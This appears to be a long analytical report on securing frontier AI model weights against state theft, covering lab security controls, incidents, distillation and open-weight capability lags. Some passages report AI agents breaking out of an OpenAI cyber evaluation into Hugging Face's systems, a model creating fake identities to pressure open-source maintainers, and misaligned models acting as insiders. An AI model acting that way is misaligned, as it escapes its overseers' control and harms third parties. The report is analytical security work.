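When it activated ASL-3 in May 2025, Anthropic reported more than 100 new security controls. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access is temporary. Staff devices block unapproved programs. Anthropic also limits how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights, but it called these limits "preliminary". It expected to tighten them until getting the weights out unnoticed would be very difficult, and thought it might eventually have to move the weights to an isolated network.

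These measures are closer to RAND's SL3 than to its SL4, which requires hardware limits on every connection. Staffing was also at about the SL3 level, with 5.2 percent of Anthropic's employees working in security or related roles, compared with RAND's suggested minimum of 5 percent. But a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3, because RAND expects SL3 to stop company insiders, while Anthropic's ASL-3 excludes insiders who can get access to the weights.

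Outside auditors reviewed an early design of the ASL-3 controls and, according to Anthropic, made important suggestions. Anthropic also holds general certifications such as ISO 27001, which show that it manages security systematically but not that it can stop an intelligence service. The company's list of remaining work included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls".

Anthropic's later documents describe state-proof security as still to be developed. Besides the research projects described earlier, the company aims in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements across its internal systems by July 2027. Anthropic redacts the public version, partly to avoid helping attackers, but gives the full text to its employees, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust.

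Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026, the first under its new policy, has a section on weight security. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, identifies AI hacking as the main reason for changes throughout the August edition, including its appendix on weight security, even though Anthropic's policy has no threshold for AI hacking. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) that Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. This matters for theft because a misaligned model inside the company could act as an insider.

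### The dispute over partner companies

Anthropic's models also run on other companies' machines, which led to a public dispute over whether Anthropic met even ASL-3. A critic argued online that hundreds of people, or perhaps only tens, at these companies had the opportunity and a motive to steal the weights. Anthropic appeared to count many of them as "sophisticated insiders" and so to exclude them from the threats ASL-3 covers. The critic thought this was far from obvious from the policy.

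A member of Anthropic's staff replied that they thought the company was highly protected against every group ASL-3 covers. They took this to include partner employees who have physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. They added that Anthropic would still treat a theft by an attacker ASL-3 excludes as a security incident. But they did not know all the details of how the company had checked its partners' controls, and the judgment was not theirs to make.

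The critic still doubted that Anthropic was meeting its commitment, but conceded that this depended on who at the partners had authorised access. ASL-3 covers the partners' senior executives, who are among the people with the strongest motive, only if they don't have that access. In that case, Anthropic needs evidence that its partners' controls would stop them. In its 2025 report, Anthropic required partners to have equivalent controls, including approval by several people and protection against insiders. Settling the dispute would require the list of people with access and the results of any checks on the partners.

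### What OpenAI claimed for Astra

In 2026 OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks. That designation concerns hacking ability, not help with a weapons program, and Astra scored below OpenAI's provisional limits on all four of its current tests for Critical biological ability. Astra is still the nearest real test of the argument, because OpenAI had declared it dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards and it had obvious value to states.

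On August 7, when OpenAI could no longer rule out the Critical level, it promised "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new requirements. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described network controls designed to stop a single break-in from opening a path to the internet or to other internal networks. OpenAI had also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced employees' and systems' standing privileges. A significant number of workloads were still on hold, and OpenAI acknowledged great cost and delay to its research.

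OpenAI confirmed the designation on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026), which lists malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as routes to severe harm, but not theft of the weights. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, OpenAI wrote that it encrypts Astra's checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and has tightened access to them. A short passage on security mentions limits on outbound data, tools to detect attempts to take the weights, and an insider-risk program. The passage does not specify which attackers these measures should stop or name anyone outside the company who checked them.

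OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation on a fuller, confidential report on the safeguards, and the company's leaders then decided that the safeguards were sufficient for release. Outside organisations tested other things. For example, the security firm Irregular measured Astra's hacking ability, and four private firms tried to jailbreak the model. Outsiders have no independent finding on OpenAI's weight security, though this does not show that it is weak.

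Most of Astra's published safeguards work only while OpenAI controls the model. In one test of advanced hacking tasks, even customers approved for Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's program for cyber defenders, got full help with only 3.5 percent of requests. A thief could remove such limits. Encrypting the checkpoints protects stored copies but not a running model.

OpenAI calls Astra the most capable model it has broadly deployed. That broad deployment also makes SL4 unlikely, because a large public service would quickly exceed RAND's suggested limit on outbound data, as calculated earlier. A developer could argue for a different limit, but it would have to explain what replaces the lost protection.

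Google DeepMind's published levels are recommended targets, not an audited account of how well Google protects its weights, so they do not show whether Google meets the standard.

### Estimates from outside the companies

In a February 2024 talk published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), Jeffrey Ladish offered an "informed guess" that most developers were between SL2 and SL3. Ladish worked on security at Anthropic until 2022 and then ran Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI misuse. He no longer had inside access when he gave the talk, and Anthropic had gone from two part-time security staff when he was there to a few dozen. He also guessed that SL5 might cost about a third of an AI company's budget and would put the first company to pay for it at a disadvantage.

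In *Security*, a May talk, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. She thought a few might have started on SL4, while some were much further behind. She said some weights were still on researchers' laptops. As co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, she had regular contact with the industry, but she presented this as her own estimate and noted that nobody had stated it publicly.

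The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which covers events up to at least April 2026, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. The three estimates are consistent with gradual progress, but they are not strong independent evidence, because all of them use RAND's scale, none cites an audit, and people who campaign for better security have some reason to emphasise shortcomings. However, the companies' own statements support the same conclusion, and a developer with SL4 could gain customers and political goodwill by having a trusted reviewer confirm it.

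### What intruders have reached

Several incidents in 2026 exposed weaknesses at AI companies, though none is publicly known to have cost a developer its model weights.

| When | What happened | What the people or agents involved reached |
|---|---|---|
| March | Internal documents about Anthropic's unreleased model Mythos leaked | Information about the model |
| April | An unauthorised group got in through a contractor's access to Anthropic's systems | The Mythos Preview model itself, though not, as far as is known, a copy of its weights |
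| July | OpenAI's own AI agents broke out of a cyber evaluation | Systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data |
| July | Researchers from Hacktron AI entered OpenAI's systems and reported it | Internal systems, reportedly without compromising a model |
| October | The startup Cathedral broke into Anthropic's business software | Business systems, but not the weights, according to Anthropic |

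An operational failure made the March leak public, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Curry (2026) reported in *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises ‘Unprecedented’ Security Concerns* that the leaked documents described the model as Anthropic's most capable yet. A state would learn from such a leak which model to steal, but not how to steal it.

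The April incident is more worrying for weight security because the group got in through a contractor. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview, but the group reached it on the day the limited release began. If a contractor's access had extended to the weights, the same kind of weakness could have allowed an irreversible theft.

The Hugging Face incident began inside OpenAI, so it tested whether the company could contain its agents. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the hack until a week after it happened. In a week, a thief could copy a 2-terabyte file at about 3.3 megabytes per second, which many office connections can handle. The comparison is inexact because the agents were not copying weights, and a large, steady transfer might have set off a different alarm. But a developer that relies on catching a thief partway through the copying has to notice in much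 less than a week.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its system flags suspicious activity by a model. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes. At 3.3 megabytes per second, a model could copy only about 12 gigabytes in that hour, or 0.6 percent of the file. However, the system monitors AI models, so it might not catch a human spy who copies the weights by other means.

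### How AI hacking raises the bar

RAND's attacker classes depend partly on how many skilled people an operation has, and AI models can now do some of those people's work. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) concludes that AI has collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored operations and individuals. In another analysis, Anthropic found that the share of AI-using attackers it rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 percent between the first and second halves of a year. These figures rely on Anthropic's own ratings and cover only attackers it knew about.

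Astra's test results suggest that software defenses are weakening. OpenAI built 22 challenges around flaws in the kinds of software that its own systems use to confine programs, read files and control outbound traffic. Astra solved 10, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved one. In a separate test, Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a hardened operating system and built a working exploit within 12 hours, with no expert guiding its research.

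OpenAI stresses that its security does not depend on any one of these programs, because others surround them. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. So a leading model does not get through every defense, but it may get through each layer more often. If AI raised an attacker's chance of getting through each layer from 50 to 70 percent, and the layers were independent, the chance of getting through all four of RAND's SL4 layers would rise from 6 to 24 percent. The chance of getting through all eight SL5 layers would rise from 0.4 to about 6 percent.

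The risk extends beyond software to people. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos created fake online identities to pressure people into approving malicious changes to an open-source project, according to a news article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. AI developers depend on many such projects, so this tactic could help an attacker break into their systems through a supplier.

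A developer that kept its 2024 defenses unchanged could therefore fall from SL3 to a lower level, even if none of its controls had failed. Criminals with AI might work like a better-staffed group, but AI can't easily give them a state's legal cover, intercepted communications or recruits inside the company, so the gap between criminals and top-tier states would narrow but not close.

Defenders can use the same abilities. OpenAI uses its models to simulate attacks on its own research systems, and expects models to do most security work soon. After testing Astra on the operating system and a browser, OpenAI had it write vulnerability reports and patches, which OpenAI could pass to the software's makers. A developer also has its own source code and can use its newest model before outsiders do, so it can look for flaws first. IAPS's *After Mythos* argues that restricted releases can give defenders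 a similar advantage if government agencies share threat information quickly.

This advantage is greatest for software flaws, provided the developer fixes them in time. Patches don't prevent bribery, though a model can help spot an employee who behaves suspiciously. Relying on AI for defense also gives models more access to sensitive systems. Thiergart argued in her talk that developers need to treat the models themselves as a new kind of insider threat.

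### What an outsider would need to see

To check a claim of SL4 or SL5, a reviewer would need to know exactly which models, which copies of the weights and which date it covers. The reviewer would also need:

- a full list of those copies, including any at cloud partners, and of everyone who can reach them
- the network design, and permission to measure how much data can leave each system
- records of incidents, exceptions and cases in which someone overrode a control
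- evidence on staff vetting and on the suppliers of hardware and software
- permission to attack the systems repeatedly, without warning most of the staff.

Even a long series of failed test attacks would provide limited assurance. Imitating an OC4 operation could cost up to $10 million. If ten comparable, independent tests of that size all failed, the reviewer could be 95 percent confident only that an attack of this kind succeeds less than 26 percent of the time. Thirty failed tests would lower that bound to about 10 percent but could cost up to $300 million. Reviewers would therefore have to rely heavily on the design and on tests of individual parts.

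SL5 is even harder to verify. Only a leading intelligence service could closely imitate an OC5 operation, and it would not want to reveal its best methods to a company. A government might tell the public only whether the developer had passed. The test would also have to be repeated regularly, because staff and equipment change and AI models get better at hacking.

Outside reviews so far have mostly not covered weight security. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, for instance, METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence on automated research in the February Risk Report. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic proposes that every frontier developer have an independent evaluator publish a review of its evaluations and risk reports. Developers would also have to guard against threats from inside and outside the company and publish a high-level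 description of their security. That description would not be enough to verify SL4, though an evaluator with confidential access could check more.

A June 2026 legislative proposal from Anthropic (2026) would also count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, whereas California's SB 53 does so only if the theft leads to death or injury. Under that definition, a developer could not treat a theft as minor just because nobody had yet been hurt, but it would still have to detect the theft.

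## What can a state obtain without stealing the weights?

A state needs stolen weights for its weapons program only if it can't get similar help more easily elsewhere. It has at least six other ways to get that help. Their value depends mostly on whether the state can use the model in private and how close that model is to the best in existence.

| Route | What the state gets | What it lacks compared with stolen weights | Main safeguard |
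|---|---|---|---|
| Using a hosted model through an intermediary | A leading model at full strength, with no hardware to buy | Privacy, control over refusals, secure access | Customer checks, classifiers, monitoring, bans |
| Distilling a hosted model | Its own model with some of the original's abilities | Whatever it did not or could not ask about | Detection of bulk copying, altered answers |
| Downloading an open-weight model | A complete private copy that it can train further | The newest abilities | The publisher's decision before release |
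| Training a domestic model | A private model and the skill to build the next one | Speed, low cost and perhaps the newest abilities | Export controls on chips |
| Learning a rival's methods | Better or cheaper training for every later model | A working model | Secrecy inside the rival company |
| Compelling or hiring a domestic developer | That developer's best model and its staff | Anything the developer has not yet built | Domestic law and the developer's own policies |

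### Why a weapons program would avoid a foreign service

Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China, but resellers do, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). A government could probably buy access the same way. It would still face the developer's refusals and classifiers, and it could lose the account at any time.

Exposure is a bigger problem for a secret program. A weapons scientist's questions show what the program is trying to build and which problems it has not solved. The developer, which may be based in a rival country, can record every question, and a reseller may be able to read them too. Developers also build classifiers to detect such requests, so the questions that would help the program most are the most likely to attract attention.

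Using a reseller does not guarantee anonymity. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it had traced accounts to specific researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek and matched data from another campaign to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot AI. It also shares technical indicators with the authorities. Those campaigns involved large numbers of requests, and none of the targets Anthropic described was weapons research. A secret weapons program that made only a few requests would leave less evidence, but if it were discovered, its government may face sanctions or an attack, whereas a company whose accounts are banned can open new ones.

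Scientists who have a model's weights can ask it anything in private, train away its refusals and add classified test results that they could never upload to a foreign company. This secrecy makes a private model worth more to a state than a hosted one of equal ability. But the state doesn't have to steal a model to get this privacy, because an open-weight or domestic model also offers it.

### What US agencies allege about distillation

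A state can also use a hosted model to train one of its own. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency) accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The accusation appears in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

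The agencies allege that the companies extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, starting by late 2024. The abilities they list vary by company, but reasoning, coding and agentic work (multi-step tasks done with tools) recur. Others include legal work and customer service. The agencies judge that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government ordered them or received the results.

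China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless the next day. It described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use, including American companies that distil Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reported that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

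In July, the ministry had answered a similar US claim about Moonshot's model Kimi K3. It denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models, while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that some researchers also objected that the claims about K3 lacked evidence.

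Anthropic, which has given the most detailed figures, counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Observers disagree about how much distillation helped the companies. The US agencies call it the core of the companies' development strategy. Nathan Lambert, who helps to build the open model family Olmo, doubts that it is crucial. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he estimated that the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges came to 150 to 400 billion tokens. He thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model, since the comparable training set for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens.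 He expected DeepSeek's exchanges, which were far fewer, to have a negligible effect.

In the advisory, the agencies also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the original R1, so it can have contributed only to a later version. The agencies also write that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the timing makes any effect from Fable unlikely.

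Some outside evidence suggests that K3 learned from Claude's text. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Lambert attributes such answers to training on another model's outputs. These answers don't show how much of K3's ability came from Claude.

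### Why distillation copies reasoning better than facts

Early distillation copied little of what a weapons program would need. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that imitation improved a model's style and instruction following but fell short on factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Results on reasoning have since improved. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that training on a model's generated outputs recovered 96 percent of its private ability in one mathematics test.

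Some methods copy facts less well than skills. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities that the teacher model gives them. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) tested this method on four models. The students reliably learned to combine facts over several steps, even in reasoning patterns they had not seen, but gained very little new factual knowledge.

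The cause was the formula for comparing the two models. If S(x) and T(x) are the probabilities that the student and teacher give to answer x, the two usual choices are

reverse KL = Σ S(x) log(S(x) / T(x))

forward KL = Σ T(x) log(T(x) / S(x))

Training reduces the chosen quantity. Suppose the teacher assigns the correct answer to a factual question a probability of 90 percent and the student assigns it 0.1 percent. With natural logarithms, that answer contributes about 6.1 to forward KL, so training strongly pushes the student to learn it. It contributes only about −0.007 to reverse KL, because the student almost never gives that answer. When Tang and Yang replaced reverse KL with forward KL, factual knowledge transferred again.

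Someone who distils a foreign hosted model usually can't calculate either quantity, because the developer doesn't reveal all the probabilities. They train on the text of the answers instead, which works more like forward KL. This can transfer facts, but mainly those the teacher has stated. To copy specialised weapons knowledge this way, a state would have to ask for it repeatedly and get past the classifiers, exposing its program just as an ordinary user would.

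The effect of distillation also depends on the stage of training. In tests with a small student model, *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) found that both formulas improved reasoning at the expense of factual recall when applied midway through training. None of these experiments tested weapons-related abilities. But a state program has its own specialists and archives, so it may need a model's reasoning more than its facts, and reasoning seems easier to copy.

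A distiller also has to do most of the remaining training itself. Lambert points out that the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. The student model has to generate those attempts itself, which takes most of the computation. He expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning becomes a larger part of training.

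Developers can make distillation harder but can't stop it. The agencies recommend that they look for suspicious patterns of use, subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers and share information with one another. Developers can also send suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*. They can also add noise to answers, but this can make a model less accurate for honest customers.

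### What an open-weight model offers

A state can download an open-weight model and get nearly everything it would get by stealing weights, except the newest abilities. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open language model when Moonshot introduced it in July 2026. The Insider reported that it beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks, but not Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

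Most governments could run such a model. Compressed to 4 bits per weight, K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits in the memory of about 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A practical system would need somewhat more chips, but a weapons laboratory with a few dozen users wouldn't need a national computing program to run it.

Training the model further on the program's own records takes more chips and skilled engineers. The records could supply facts missing from the public training data, such as the results of failed experiments. How much this would add is unknown, and a small program may have too few records to teach a model much. A stolen model would need the same data and work, so the difference between the two would still be their starting ability.

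A developer can test a model before publishing its weights and decide to withhold them, but it cannot recall copies after release. A developer that protects its own weights can influence whether competitors publish theirs only by persuading them or their governments.

### Training a model at home

A state with its own AI industry can also train a model. This costs more than DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million for training V3 suggests. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, and that analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The US agencies say the figure also leaves out the true cost of data obtained through distillation.

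Export controls on advanced chips are the main outside obstacle to domestic training. The White House has accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with restricted Nvidia chips and of getting access to such chips in Thailand. If the accusations are right, the controls raise the cost of domestic training more than they prevent it.

Weaker developers are also unlikely to catch up through better ideas alone. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, an analysis from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, predicts that the developers with the most computing power will keep finding most of the important innovations because they can run more experiments and pay more. Early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are around twice those at DeepSeek after adjusting for local prices.

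A weapons program, however, needs only a model good enough for its purpose, not the best one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the same performance takes one eighth of the computing power after two years. Losing access to distillation would probably not stop this progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent companies more than large technology firms.

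### Why methods are harder to protect than weights

A state can also develop its own models faster by learning how a rival trains its models. Linwei Ding's theft from Google shows that insiders can take technical know-how without taking any weights. RAND's 2026 report on "algorithmic insights" covers training methods, model designs and techniques for improving or running a finished model.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal such insights, compared with 38 for weights. The six additions are surveillance from outside, surveillance from inside, looking over someone's shoulder, drawing secrets out in conversation, former employees, and poisoned training data that makes a model reveal methods. The experts RAND consulted considered human intelligence the most serious threat. They also thought even an amateur could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords or indiscreet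 former staff.

A developer can keep weights on a few servers and limit how much data leaves them, but methods exist in code, documents, meetings and people's memories, and researchers have to share them to do their jobs. The most valuable methods can also be very short. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that someone could have leaked the attention mechanism, the idea behind nearly all current language models, in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

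RAND therefore defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, each matched to the attacker class with the same number. These levels supplement the protection of weights.

| Level | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Intrusion detection and private test copies of AI systems |
| ISL2 | Need-to-know sharing between teams, security training, exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with lists of authorised people, a ban on personal devices for AI research, monitoring for unusual staff behaviour |
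| ISL4 | Cryptographic barriers between compartments, strict travel rules, soundproof and radio-shielded rooms |
| ISL5 | Work only in isolated facilities, no staff in more than one top compartment, living quarters on site |

ISL5 would especially hinder AI research because good ideas often come from combining work in different areas. A developer might reasonably choose strong protection for its weights and only ISL2 for its methods, as RAND suggests. A leading AI power could then catch up more easily by obtaining the methods than by stealing the weights.

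Most stolen methods are of little use to a state that lacks the chips, data and engineers to apply them. Techniques for improving a finished model are an exception because they are often cheap. RAND warns that small teams could use them to strengthen public models without paying for full training. Even a state with few resources might therefore benefit from applying a leaked technique to an open-weight model.

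### Using a developer at home

A government with capable AI companies can hire one or legally compel it to cooperate. The government's weapons scientists would then get a private model, its future versions, and engineers who understand it. Anthropic and Just Security both warn that distilled abilities could reach military and intelligence services this way, though Anthropic gives no example of a weapons program receiving them.

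A foreign developer can do almost nothing about this route except make its own models harder to copy. Staff at the domestic company might object or leak the arrangement, and the country's laws might limit what the government can demand, but these obstacles are much weaker in a state that controls its companies closely. The state still can't get abilities that its companies have not built.

### How much stolen weights still add

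The weapons value of a stolen model should therefore include only the help it gives beyond the state's best private alternative. In the earlier example, State B valued a model at $10 billion for general uses and $8 billion for weapons, and a top-priority theft paid off only if the model was worth more than $15 billion. If an open-weight model already gives State B half of the weapons help, the stolen model is worth only $14 billion, and the theft no longer pays off. State B would go back to a routine operation, which SL4 would probably stop. The open-weight model would also reduce the general value, so the effect could be larger.

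The case that a leading AI power such as China must steal the weights is weak. All six routes are open to it, and a domestic developer can give its weapons scientists a private model that is probably not far behind the best. Distillation and leaked methods help that developer catch up. Theft is necessary for weapons purposes only while a foreign model can do something important that no domestic or open-weight model can. The state may still want the weights for their general value.

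A state without its own AI industry has fewer choices. It has no developer to compel, and it lacks the engineers and chips to train a model, distil one or make much use of a rival's methods. It could ask an ally for access to a private model, but the ally would learn about the state's weapons program and could refuse. Using a foreign company's AI service would expose the program to a possible enemy. That leaves open-weight models. Until one of them can give as much help with weapons as a stolen model would, the premise that a state must steal weights to get that help is fairly strong for this state.

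But this kind of state would probably have to hire hackers, buy a stolen copy or get one from another state to obtain well-protected weights. The case for SL5 therefore depends on how soon open-weight models cross the threshold and whether a leading cyber power would share its copy before then.

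## How long does protecting the weights keep its value?

Weight security keeps an ability from a state only until the state gets it another way, most likely from an open-weight model or from its own developers. If that takes four months, even perfect security delays the state by only about four months. The value of security that can stop a state therefore depends on the capability lag, meaning the time others need to match a leading model, and on how much harm the delay prevents.

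### Putting a price on delay

Let m be the number of months by which stronger security delays the state, h the expected harm it avoids in each of those months, and c its extra cost. The net benefit is

m × h − c

As an invented example, suppose that a state with the ability causes $250 million of expected damage a month, and that stronger security cuts the chance of theft from 50 to 10 percent. Then h, the expected damage prevented per month of delay, is 40 percent of $250 million, or $100 million. If the extra security costs $600 million, it pays off only when the delay is longer than six months.

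| Case | Months of delay | Harm avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 4-month lag | 4 | $400 million | −$200 million |
| A 12-month lag | 12 | $1.2 billion | +$600 million |
| A 4-month lag that theft would have closed for three models in a row | 12 | $1.2 billion | +$600 million |

In the last case, the state normally reaches each new ability four months after the leading developer. It steals one model and uses it to speed up its own research enough to reach the next two abilities at the same time as the developer. The theft therefore saves it four months on each of three abilities. This probably overstates the thief's gain, because stolen weights don't include the methods for training the next model.

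The delay can differ from the published lag. Researchers usually measure lags between release dates, but a spy can steal a model as soon as its training ends. If a developer uses a model internally for two months before release, and a state needs three months to steal it and get it running, a four-month lag gives a delay of 4 + 2 − 3 = 3 months. The delay is shorter if a rival developer has an equally capable model and weaker security, because the state can steal that one instead.

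### How far behind open-weight models are

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October 2025, it had estimated an average lag of three months since January 2023. Both estimates use an index that combines scores from many benchmarks.

For each day in the 2026 period, Epoch's researchers took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. They re-estimated the scores many times from random samples of the data, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. This test is lenient, and the lag grows to six months if the open model has to score higher outright. Epoch also warns that the true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks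 and leading companies don't always release their best models.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which used some unpublished tests, found a longer lag. In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, while the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen suggested about two months. CAISI's statistical model gives the chance that an AI model solves a task as

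p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI fitted these values to results in hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, with equal weight for each field. On the resulting scale, GPT-5.5 had more than ten times DeepSeek V4's odds of solving a given task, although the two models came out in the same week. A lag of a few months can therefore be a large difference in ability.

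The lag also varies by field. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the open-weight model, released in June, as comparable to an American model from December in overall ability and to one from February in hacking. The lag was therefore about six months overall but only four in hacking.

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a similar range for hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from most of 2025. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks that take many steps to attack. One of these networks, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

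On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models four months older. It did worse on the simulated network, where it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse there than a seven-month-old model that wasn't among the leaders in hacking even when new, so its lag on long attacks seems to exceed the seven months in AISI's headline range. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of these tests.

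A newer open-weight model, GLM-5.3, came out in August. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found its score on Epoch's hacking index comparable to the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. But on a test of building exploits for the Chrome browser, it nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only about four months before GLM-5.3 came out. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

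Other measures give different impressions. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese model only 3 percent behind its American rivals (81.1 against 83.4) on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). That gap is in scores, not months, and CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 suggest that the gap can be small on some tests and large on others.

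The lag may also grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect. Under the invented figures above, a nine-month delay turns the $200 million loss into a $300 million gain. Stricter limits on distillation and chips would make weight security more valuable because they close off quicker ways to get the same ability.

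### Why the lag in weapons work could be different

None of these evaluations measures a lag in weapons-relevant biology or chemistry, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results. CAISI tested how readily and in how much detail GLM-5.2 would answer sensitive biological questions, but not whether its answers were correct. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that leading models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments, but its estimate that open models trail by four to eight months comes from outside data, not those tests.

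The closest available evidence is CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with closed models on general science questions. The table shows their percentage scores on these questions and on two tests of practical computer work.

| Test | Content | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad problems in the same sciences | 74.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
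| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language (unpublished test) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench | Building exploits from known flaws | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 is close to the leaders in science and far behind them in practical work. All three models score above 90 percent on GPQA Diamond, so the test doesn't separate them well, and the close scores are only weak evidence that open-weight models could soon help nearly as much with biology and chemistry as closed ones. The problems that a state program's own specialists haven't solved probably resemble long, unfamiliar tasks more than exam questions. The lag for a state program may therefore be longer than the science scores suggest, while the lag for novices, who need more basic help, may be shorter.

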